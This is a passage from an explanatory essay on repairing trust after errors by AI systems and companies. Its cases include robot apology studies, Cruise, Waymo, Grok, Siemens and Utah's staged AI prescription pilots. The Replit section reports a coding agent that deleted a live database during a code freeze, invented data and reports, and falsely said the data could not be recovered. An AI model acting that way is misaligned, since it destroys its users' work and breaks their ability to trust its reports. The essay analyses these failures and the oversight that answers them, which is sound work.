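The next mistake breaks a promise to do better, which could make the system look dishonest as well as incompetent. Even so, promises did no worse than apologies or explanations in the Michigan experiment. Perhaps people don't take a robot's promise very seriously. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested what happens when an AI agent or its operator breaks a specific promise, such as never to delete a file without asking. People would notice a broken promise of that kind much more easily than a failure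 to "do better".

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023 and listed twelve components of an apology. Two of them distinguish a promise from a changed rule. "Reform" means expressing a resolve to prevent a repeat, and "demonstration" means following through. In the paper's example, a waiter looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. Saying "I will keep my phone away" is reform, and putting the phone away is demonstration.

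The review also cites a study by Engelhardt and Hansson in which an apology restored an agent's likeability but did much less to restore its perceived intelligence. This fits the view that trust repair has to address the quality that failed.

Results on human–robot trust repair are mixed. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) suggests that one cause may be differences in how people perceive a robot's mind. An apology from a robot might work better on someone who believes that the robot can feel emotion. An operator can avoid relying on that belief by having a manager apologise instead.

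Losing trust can also keep a system from earning it back. In the University of Michigan's *Robot*, a press release about the three-mistake experiment, Esterwood said that a robot that has learned from its mistake may never get the chance to do better. Robert added that people may work around the robot and perform worse themselves. At the shop, clerks who no longer trust the agent might start rechecking every $20 refund, leaving them less time for the large claims that need their attention.

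### Explaining a refusal

Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot partner and rate their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. Halfway through, the player needed the robot's help with a fire, but the robot did not come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

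| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust. But by the end, players who had received it trusted the robot almost as much as before, while the others had regained only about half the trust they lost. The robot behaved identically in both versions after the refusal. If the researchers had measured trust only once, right after the message, they would have concluded that explaining made little difference.

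Players also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and its results are less clear. Average trust fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size and each group had only 19 players, so the questionnaire is weak evidence that the explanation helped.

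To the customer, an escalation looks much like this refusal. The shop's agent declines to pay a $240 claim for reasons the customer can't see, and someone else deals with it later. If the finding carries over, customers told "A member of staff checks every claim of $100 or more" should end up more trusting than customers told "Your claim is under review." But the robot came back after 30 seconds, whereas a customer who waits two days may forget the explanation and remember the wait.

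### A customer's return to Replit

People can keep using a system they say they distrust, or avoid one they rate fairly well. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. Surveys and experiments often measure only stated trust or only actual use, so a case with a dated record of both is useful.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an events and online community business for software entrepreneurs, set out to build an app in 30 days with Replit's coding agent. He posted about the project almost every day. On 18 July, he reported that the agent had deleted the project's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase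 During Vibecoding Session*.

The agent had also invented data and reports, and it falsely told Lemkin that the database could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature. "I will never trust Replit again," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*.

| Date | What Lemkin said | What Lemkin did |
|---|---|---|
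| 17 July 2025 | Replit is the most addictive app he has used | Had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days |
| 18 July | The agent deleted the database and lied about it | Looked for a way to recover the data |
| 19 July | Replit should at least improve its guardrails | Resumed work |
| 20 July | Replit's announced changes are "mega improvements", but nobody can enforce a code freeze there | Carried on, and the agent broke another freeze |
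| 22 July | He is not a fan of the company, but the app has advantages | Planned to keep using it, after trying a rival |
| Late 2025 | The agent is part of his team | Had built more than ten apps in 125 days |
| 2026 | This is how SaaStr runs the company | Had released more than 12 apps on Replit |

The entries for the first four dates come mainly from The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist reproduced the "mega improvements" and 22 July posts. The last two rows come from SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025) and a 2026 SaaStr post.

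Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. He also announced several changes, within 72 hours according to SaaStr. Until then, an app's test and live versions had shared one database. Replit began to separate them automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without it editing the code.

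Replit enforces the separation. Its documentation now says the agent cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database still reach the live one when a customer publishes an update. Replit flags any that could remove data and applies the changes only after the customer approves them. Lemkin's complaint about code freezes was harder to fix. SaaStr pointed out that a planning-only mode lets people avoid changing code but doesn't stop the agent from changing it during a freeze.

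A running estimate can't explain Lemkin's praise on 20 July. It came two days after the deletion, too soon for a long run of successes, and the agent broke another freeze that same day. Lemkin was responding to the announcement. Two days later he was cool towards the company again, so in the short term he looks more like one of Guo and Yang's oscillators than someone whose trust was recovering steadily.

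The return over the following months has several possible causes. The new limit made a repeat of the same deletion much less likely. The product was also useful, and Lemkin was used to it, which was the first of the three advantages he listed on 22 July. After more than 100 days, SaaStr described him as "Replit Fluent", meaning he knew what the agent could do and how to instruct it. By then Replit had also released a new version of the agent. With those other reasons to stay, Lemkin might have stayed even without the separate databases, and perhaps without much trust.

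Lemkin is also only one customer, and he has a public relationship with the company. He wrote the late-2025 post after presenting at Replit, and in May 2026 SaaStr scheduled more than ten classes with Replit at its annual event. His praise may have been sincere, but both ties gave him reasons to speak well of the product. Customers who lost data and left for a competitor are less likely to have written about what happened afterwards.

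Lemkin's statements in the week after the deletion were closer to calibrated trust than either the anger or the later enthusiasm. He warned that AI agents cannot be trusted and that users must understand exactly what data an agent can touch. He told Fortune that Replit's changes were good steps on a long journey. He also said that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent when it told him the data was gone.

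## When documented changes fail to restore trust

Replit kept Lemkin's business partly by making a repeat of the same deletion unlikely. Cruise, Waymo and xAI also announced specific changes after serious errors, but with worse results. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, updated the software behind a crash but had already given regulators an incomplete account of the crash. Its rival Waymo updated its cars, but they then made similar errors. xAI tightened control over the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, but the chatbot soon misbehaved for a reason the new controls didn't cover.

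### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise later said an outside engineering firm had found that the car misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane.

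Early news reports blamed the taxi for the whole collision and did not mention the other driver. Cruise had video showing that the reports were wrong, and its managers spent the night trying to correct the story. The fullest account of the managers' actions is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator and published. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees had the information before Cruise began briefing officials that day.

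| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that stopped just before the taxi hit the pedestrian. Cruise did not update its press statement after learning of the dragging |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably a 45-second video that included the dragging, over a poor connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging |
| NHTSA | The same video, again without mentioning the dragging, and a copy of it within hours |
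| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video without connection problems, and a full discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees |

Even with access to Cruise's records, investigators could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to let the full video "speak for itself" and had expected officials to ask questions.

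On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, effective immediately and with no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In the order, the DMV argued that the crash suggested Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. It also cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information and said Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

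Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November. If the update worked, it addressed the DMV's concern about the car, but not its concern that Cruise had withheld information. That second concern also gave the DMV reason to doubt the evidence for the update, since most of it would have to come from Cruise.

Cruise's fix could still have helped restore trust if someone independent of the company had checked it. After Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, the agency itself made every finding on the revised software. Cruise's outside reports were weaker checks. The engineering firm worked for Cruise, and Cruise published the firm's analysis with some passages removed. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), and examined what Cruise had disclosed, not whether its cars were safe. It interviewed 88 employees and contractors but none of the regulators who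 said Cruise had misled them.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise had discussed the dragging with the San Francisco police, which a company determined to hide it would hardly have done. But one executive had asked for a clip that ended when the pedestrian landed in front of the taxi. An employee made the clip, though Cruise apparently never showed it to regulators. In November 2024, ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report with NHTSA, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

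Besides apologizing, Cruise stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive and chief product officer resigned. It then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, as it scaled back its commercial plans (SiliconANGLE, 2024). But when it faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up, it offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024), which a much less repentant company could also have afforded.

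In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and planned to use its technology for driver assistance in GM's own cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. More than a year without driverless passengers must have made both problems worse, so the loss of trust probably contributed to the decision. But GM might have closed Cruise even if the company had been entirely candid. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal.

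### Waymo's fixes and what happened next

Waymo was more forthcoming about its errors. Its recall filings give dates, causes and the number of cars affected, much like the change record described earlier. In December 2025, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars had been passing stopped school buses. A car would stop or slow for a bus with flashing lights, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. An August software release had caused this by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

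The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses were busiest, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Waymo disagreed about the risk and declined. A ban during those hours would have protected the children even if the software update failed, but it would also have stopped taxi rides at some of the busiest times of the day.

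The update did not end the violations. By 19 December, the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 since the start of the school year, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Federal accident investigators described the best-documented later case, from 12 January 2026, in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up children, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

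The car had stopped and passed the decision to a person, as a good escalation rule would require, and the person got it wrong. This was different from the error Waymo had described in its recall. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers on the spot did no better. But a parent at the bus stop would have seen another Waymo car pass another school bus, two months after the company said it had updated every car.

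In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after it. That is limited evidence against the update, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo first recorded the behaviour only eight weeks before it finished updating the cars, and the inquiry opened nearly a year after that. If there had been 20 incidents in the first eight weeks and 25 in the next 48, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 80%. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will have to determine whether the update failed, or worked slowly or only in part.

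The freeway errors are harder to explain away. The table draws on Waymo's construction-zone filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and, for the autumn, on Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

| Error in 2026 | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks six times | It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it responded to closures | On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
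| The seven Bay Area cars | It restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software by 29 June | From 1 October, cars again entered closed lanes |
| The October and early November incidents | On 6 November it adjusted where its cars could drive, to reduce the risk | On 9 November there were three more, making 11 since 1 October |

The June update improved how the cars recognised construction zones, gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing. Holt (2026) reported the return a month later in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and passenger rides may have resumed later than other freeway driving.

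Phil Koopman, a driverless car specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has one explanation for why the errors kept returning, according to Clubic. He thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to an AI system that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. If he is right, teaching the cars about the closures they misread in May would not necessarily prepare them for slightly different closures in October.

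Speed also makes escalation harder. The car in Austin could wait for an answer because it had stopped. At freeway speed, a car may be among the cones before a remote assistant has looked at the picture.

### Why a good average did not settle the matter

Waymo's cars have a good overall safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses of earlier data that also supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but the crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California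 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The 82% figure is compatible with everything in the table because it is based only on crashes that cause injuries, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from driving into closed freeway lanes. The cars could have entered ten times as many closed lanes without changing the figure, as long as nobody was injured.

Counting the incursions as errors would barely change an average either. Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a confusing lane closure and the car gets half of those wrong. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's cars would enter 25 closed lanes each week, and 99.995% of trips would still avoid the error. The average is high because confusing closures are rare, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how a car behaves when it meets one.

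How much someone should trust Waymo depends on the risk they face. For a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi with a human driver, the overall crash rate is the more useful number. A road worker standing behind a row of cones needs to know how often the cars drive through cones. It can be reasonable for the passenger to trust Waymo a great deal and for the worker to trust it very little.

Repeated errors also show how well a company repairs them. Each time Waymo put its cars back on freeways, it implied that it understood the problem well enough to do so. By November 2026, it had been wrong twice in one year. Millions of safe miles are good evidence about how the cars drive, but they do not show that Waymo's next fix for construction zones will work. Experiments with robots suggest that apologies and promises cannot fully repair trust after repeated mistakes, and a regulator has even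 less reason than a laboratory volunteer to accept them as enough.

### Where California drew the line

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

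The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. A ban limited to construction zones would have required the cars to recognise those zones, which they had failed to do. A car can tell much more reliably whether it is on a freeway, because its map contains that information. A single driverless Waymo car on a California freeway would also be enough to show a breach. Waymo's adjustment on 6 November had been narrower, and three of its cars entered closed lanes three days later.

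A wider boundary also stops many harmless trips, since most freeway miles have no roadworks. The DMV limited this disruption by leaving ordinary streets open, where Waymo was still providing more than half a million trips a week. Rules adopted in April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The ban does not address school buses, which Waymo's cars mostly meet on the streets that remain open.

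Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority outside California. This was its second such pause of the year. It continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The wider pause probably looked more like a concession than a voluntary step, because it came days after the ban and after millions of people had watched a video of the car on Interstate 280.

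To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The published statements don't include a required number of trials or an acceptable error rate, so outsiders can't yet judge how strict the test will be.

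The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Waymo had already updated its software for the first, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It said it was still working on a remedy for the second, which concerned closed freeway lanes. Admitting this was probably wiser than announcing another quick fix, since people had seen what happened after the June fix.

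### Grok's published instructions

A regulator can order driverless cars off the road, but xAI mostly decided for itself what to change after problems with its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each conversation. Somebody had got round the company's review process and told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish the system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It hoped that publication would strengthen users' trust in Grok.

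xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. One such change could be an individual's fault, but after a second within three months, a weak review process looks like the more important cause. xAI's promise of extra checks was a sensible response to that weakness.

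On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. in California, xAI updated code that Grok depended on. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies the following evening, and later apologised and removed the code responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the update added an outdated instruction to the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

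| What xAI promised in May | Would it have prevented the May incident? | Would it have prevented the July incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the system prompts | Perhaps, if the rogue edit had appeared in the published copy and someone had noticed it in time | Probably not, because the old instruction came in through other code |
| Review every change to the prompts | Yes, if nobody could get round the review | Only if xAI treated a code update as a change to the prompts |
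| Monitor answers around the clock | No, but it could have ended the incident sooner | No, but it could have ended the incident sooner |

The measures were reasonable safeguards against an employee editing a particular set of instructions, but in July the text that reached Grok changed by a different route. Readers of the published file also can't tell whether Grok is receiving exactly that text.

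Monitoring should have helped whatever the cause, since extremist posts look the same however they arise. Yet the episode lasted about 16 hours, according to Maginative. The monitoring team may not have been operating by July, or it may have noticed the posts but lacked the authority to switch Grok off. xAI had published its prompts, but it offered no comparable evidence about the monitoring, such as response times or who could stop the replies.

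A better rule would have covered any change to the text Grok receives, whether in the prompt file or elsewhere in the code. Before each change took effect, xAI could have tested a copy of Grok on a few hundred provocative posts, including those from earlier incidents. With this test, xAI wouldn't have needed to guess where the next bad instruction would come from.

Even that might not have been enough, because the company and its founder gave different accounts of the cause. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but on 12 July Elon Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be partly right if the old instruction drew out tendencies the model had learned in training. In that case, removing the instruction would leave the tendencies in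 place, and publishing the prompts would not reveal them.

Grok failed in a different way around the turn of 2026, when users on X asked it to undress people in photographs and it produced sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Nobody had to tamper with the system prompt to get these images. In January xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers, then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Only the block limited what Grok could do, since charging for a harmful service mainly reduces the number of people who use it.

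### How the cases differ

Cruise updated its software to fix the cause its engineers had found, but closed its taxi service before anyone could see how the update performed with passengers. Its most pressing problem was that regulators had reason to doubt what it told them. Waymo had described its errors in detail, and more detail would not have kept its cars out of closed lanes. It needed a fix that worked on closures the cars had not encountered before, or a boundary that did not rely on recognising closures. xAI had to define its problem more broadly than how one bad instruction had reached Grok.

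These problems can overlap. Grok's failures also raised doubts about xAI's explanations, and the January school-bus case had a different cause from the one in Waymo's recall. An operator should first work out which problem it has, because tighter limits on what the system may do would do little to address a false report.

The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off every public road in California, but took Waymo's off freeways only. Waymo's openness may explain the milder order, but so could either of two other differences. The Cruise crash left a woman seriously injured, while Waymo reported no injuries from the incursions. The DMV also adopted its rules on partial restrictions two and a half years after it suspended Cruise.

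The evidence about trust is also uneven. The DMV's orders are fairly direct evidence that a regulator no longer relied on Cruise, or on Waymo's freeway driving. Many people still used Waymo's cars, which made half a million trips a week, perhaps because those riders had never encountered a construction zone in one. The evidence is less clear for Grok. Turkey banned the chatbot in July 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the ban was over insults to the country's president. All three companies are well known partly because their repairs failed. Operators whose changes worked would have received much less news coverage, so these cases cannot show how often such changes fail.

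## What tighter rules cost, and how they are loosened

California's freeway ban keeps Waymo's driverless cars out of closed lanes, but it also prevents every freeway trip they would have completed safely. Any tight limit prevents some safe actions for as long as it is in place. An operator that restricts its system after an error will eventually want to loosen the rules, and has to do so without losing whatever trust the restriction won back. The longest record of a company tightening its rules and then relaxing them comes from outside AI, at the German engineering group Siemens.

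### Siemens after the bribery scandal

In November 2006, German police raided Siemens' headquarters. Investigators found more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments and learned that the company had been bribing officials for over three decades. The scandal cost Siemens about $2.5 billion, and both its chief executive and the chairman of its supervisory board resigned in 2007.

Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer (2015), in *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, used 458 articles from eight German, American and British publications to reconstruct what followed. They coded statements as positive or negative, separated the views of employees from those of outsiders such as shareholders, and checked the employees' views against a few interviews. They also listed 43 measures that Siemens took against corruption, of which 13 changed its rules and 9 added monitoring.

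| Subject of the statement | Outsiders, positive | Outsiders, negative | Employees, positive | Employees, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule changes | 24 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Trust in Siemens | 17 | 81 | 3 | 36 |

Outsiders expressed distrust from late 2006 to the end of 2008, and their positive comments began to appear in May 2008. Employees' distrust also faded from the newspapers in 2008, but very little praise replaced it, and employees kept complaining about the rules until 2012.

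Many of those complaints concerned a ten-page guideline on gifts and invitations, which Siemens introduced in September 2007 to stop bribes. The company's help desk mostly answered questions about restaurant invitations, car rides and gifts. One employee recalled that under the guideline, people could attend only one internal Christmas party, even if they worked for several departments.

Management began to loosen the rules within a month, revising them in October 2007 to make them more workable. In March 2008 the new chief executive, Peter Löscher, said that "the pendulum has swung too far". Seven of the 13 rule changes date from July 2008 or later, and all seven made the rules simpler, looser or more country-specific.

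Outsiders kept making positive statements about trust while the company loosened its rules. One reason may be that it had an independent monitor. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, took on that role in December 2008 under the company's settlement with the US authorities. In 2009 he told a newspaper that the anti-corruption programme had become user-friendly and that he heard no complaints. This may have reassured investors who worried that simpler rules would let bribery return, but Eberl and colleagues did not test whether it did.

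The evidence that trust recovered is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The study found only seventeen positive statements in more than four years. The biggest change was that negative statements stopped, but newspapers also stop printing complaints when a story gets old. Journalists are also unlikely to quote a salesman who finds the gift policy reasonable. By the end of 2008, Siemens had replaced its leaders, paid large fines and pleaded guilty in the United States, so nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of everything else.

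The case also differs from an AI error because people at Siemens had knowingly paid the bribes, and the new rules treated their honest colleagues as possible suspects. The shop's $100 limit restricts its refund agent, and nobody is accusing the clerks of anything. The clerks may well resent the extra work, but they have less reason to feel insulted by the rule. The case applies more easily to outsiders, since customers and investors judge both kinds of rule from a distance and bear little of the daily inconvenience.

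### What a tight limit costs

Suppose the shop's clerks review 300 claims a month between $100 and $500, with an average value of $250. At $4 a review, this costs $1,200 a month. Right after the error, when the shop estimated the agent's error rate at 5%, each review saved an average of $10 (0.05 × 250 × 0.8), so the limit saved $1,800 a month more than it cost. If the shop then fixes the receipt problem and the error rate falls to 1%, each review saves only $2 and the limit loses $600 a month.

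The shop may not notice unnecessary reviews, because their cost is just part of the wage bill, whereas somebody has to explain a false refund to the owners. An operator that looks only at errors will therefore tend to keep its limits in place too long.

Tighter rules can make customers wait longer. Under the shop's escalation rule, someone with an honest $240 claim can wait up to eight working hours because someone else once forged a receipt. In medicine, the wait can harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defends AI renewal of psychiatric prescriptions partly by arguing that faster renewals prevent avoidable deterioration in patients' mental health, in a state where most counties have too few mental health providers.

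Tighter rules also make the system less useful. If most refunds are for more than $100, the agent mostly forwards claims to clerks, and the shop may be paying for both the agent and the work the agent was supposed to do.

Staff may then work around the rule. Eberl and colleagues argue that no written rule can cover every situation, so people have to interpret rules and sometimes break them to serve their purpose. If management responds to each departure with more detailed rules, employees may turn to what earlier research called "creative compliance", which means following a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. At the shop, a clerk with a long queue might advise a customer to split a $180 claim into two claims of $90. The agent would pay both, and the records would show no violation.

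The shop can search its records for pairs of claims like these. A rise in their number is a sign that the queue is too long or the limit too low. Banning split claims would fix neither problem. Eberl and colleagues would leave employees some discretion and rely on shared norms to keep them from abusing it. That is reasonable for clerks, who could be allowed to release an obviously honest claim at once if they record why. It is a worse idea for the agent, because models often break rules that exist only as instructions.

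### Too much trust and too little

Stevens, MacDuffie and Helper (2015) argue in *Reorienting and Recalibrating Inter-organizational Relationships* that the benefits of trust rise to an optimum and then fall. Too much trust leads to complacency and unchecked performance. Too little leads a company to overspend on protection, underestimate its partner and lose access to what the partner knows. If they are right, an owner who tightens the rules is not always safer for the extra caution. They based the argument on years of interviews at two carmakers, Nissan and Honda, and their suppliers.

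Nissan went from being too lenient with its suppliers to being too harsh. Until the late 1990s it bought from long-standing suppliers largely regardless of performance, at prices above world levels, and it lost money in nine of the decade's ten years. In 1999 it announced that it would cut the number of suppliers from 1,145 to 600 and require the rest to reduce costs by 20% in three years. Suppliers accepted this, expecting to share in the recovery as they had in the hardship. But when Nissan met its targets a year early, in 2002, it demanded equally severe cuts again. The suppliers felt betrayed and stopped investing in the relationship, and by 2004 Nissan was bringing back some of the practices it had abolished.

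In the United States, Honda began with small orders and gave suppliers larger ones as they proved themselves. It kept two suppliers for most components, compared their performance continually and shifted business between them. Stevens and colleagues call such small, early corrections "recalibration", and call what a company needs after trust has gone badly wrong "reorientation". They compare recalibration to factory control limits, where staff deal with small variations routinely and take more drastic action when a reading falls outside the limits.

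The study does not measure where the optimum lies. The researchers judged it from what people told them, and they chose Honda's suppliers from a list Honda provided. Nissan was also escaping a crisis at home while Honda was building a new supply base abroad, so Honda's gradual approach might have been harder for Nissan. Still, operators often swing in much the same way after an AI error. If the shop had sampled refunds all along, it might have tightened its checks earlier and by less.

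Optimal trust here means whatever level of trust best serves the business relationship, which is not quite the same as calibrated trust. For a refund agent, the two should usually agree, because a shop pays false refunds if it trusts the agent more than its reliability warrants and wastes time on unnecessary reviews if it trusts the agent less.

### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

An operator that gives authority back gradually needs written conditions for each step and a rule for reversing it if something goes wrong. Utah has published unusually clear examples. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with other regulators to relax a state rule for a company testing an AI product, initially for up to 12 months. None of the prescribing pilots described here began as a response to an AI error, so they can show how to write such conditions but not whether meeting them restores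 trust.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by an AI system. The system examines a scan of the patient's face, asks about medical history and chooses from eight creams and other topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages.

| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
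| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after the AI has sent it |
| All later patients | A sample of at least 10%, once a month |

Pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. After the 100th patient, the pilot moves on only if the AI's prescriptions have matched the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI has not missed a single "hard stop", meaning a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a physician. The state must also approve each move, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If there is a severe adverse reaction, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must report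 it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

The 95% condition is fairly loose for a sample of this size. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. The strength of the condition on hard stops, which sounds much stricter, depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only ten of the first 100 should have, and the AI caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such patients. Planted cases would help, just as planted forgeries test the shop's clerks. The office says that independent auditors stress-test the safeguards, which may partly serve the same purpose.

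Utah set higher standards for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests beforehand and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, and then review random monthly samples. The state has reason to ask for more evidence because a mistake with an antidepressant can do more damage than a mistake with an acne cream.

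Utah also corrected a weak condition in its first pilot, with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines. Originally, the system could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per medicine. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions of its own. Utah also removed two drugs from the list. About three months after the launch, physicians or other licensed practitioners still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

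The published schedule did not satisfy the state's doctors. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was a controlled test, and the pilot continued. Nolla, by contrast, met with the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The board's objection to the Doctronic pilot was partly about who had a say in the conditions, which better results could not have resolved.

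Other critics object to the loosening itself. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't show an AI is safe to use without a physician's prior approval. This objection is serious because a physician who reads the same short questionnaire as the AI may agree with it every time, while both miss something an examination would have revealed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous", which is a fair description of the plan. Whether episodic review makes patients less safe depends on how carefully physicians would otherwise read large numbers of routine requests, and the evidence on overloaded reviewers is not encouraging.

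### A schedule for the refund agent

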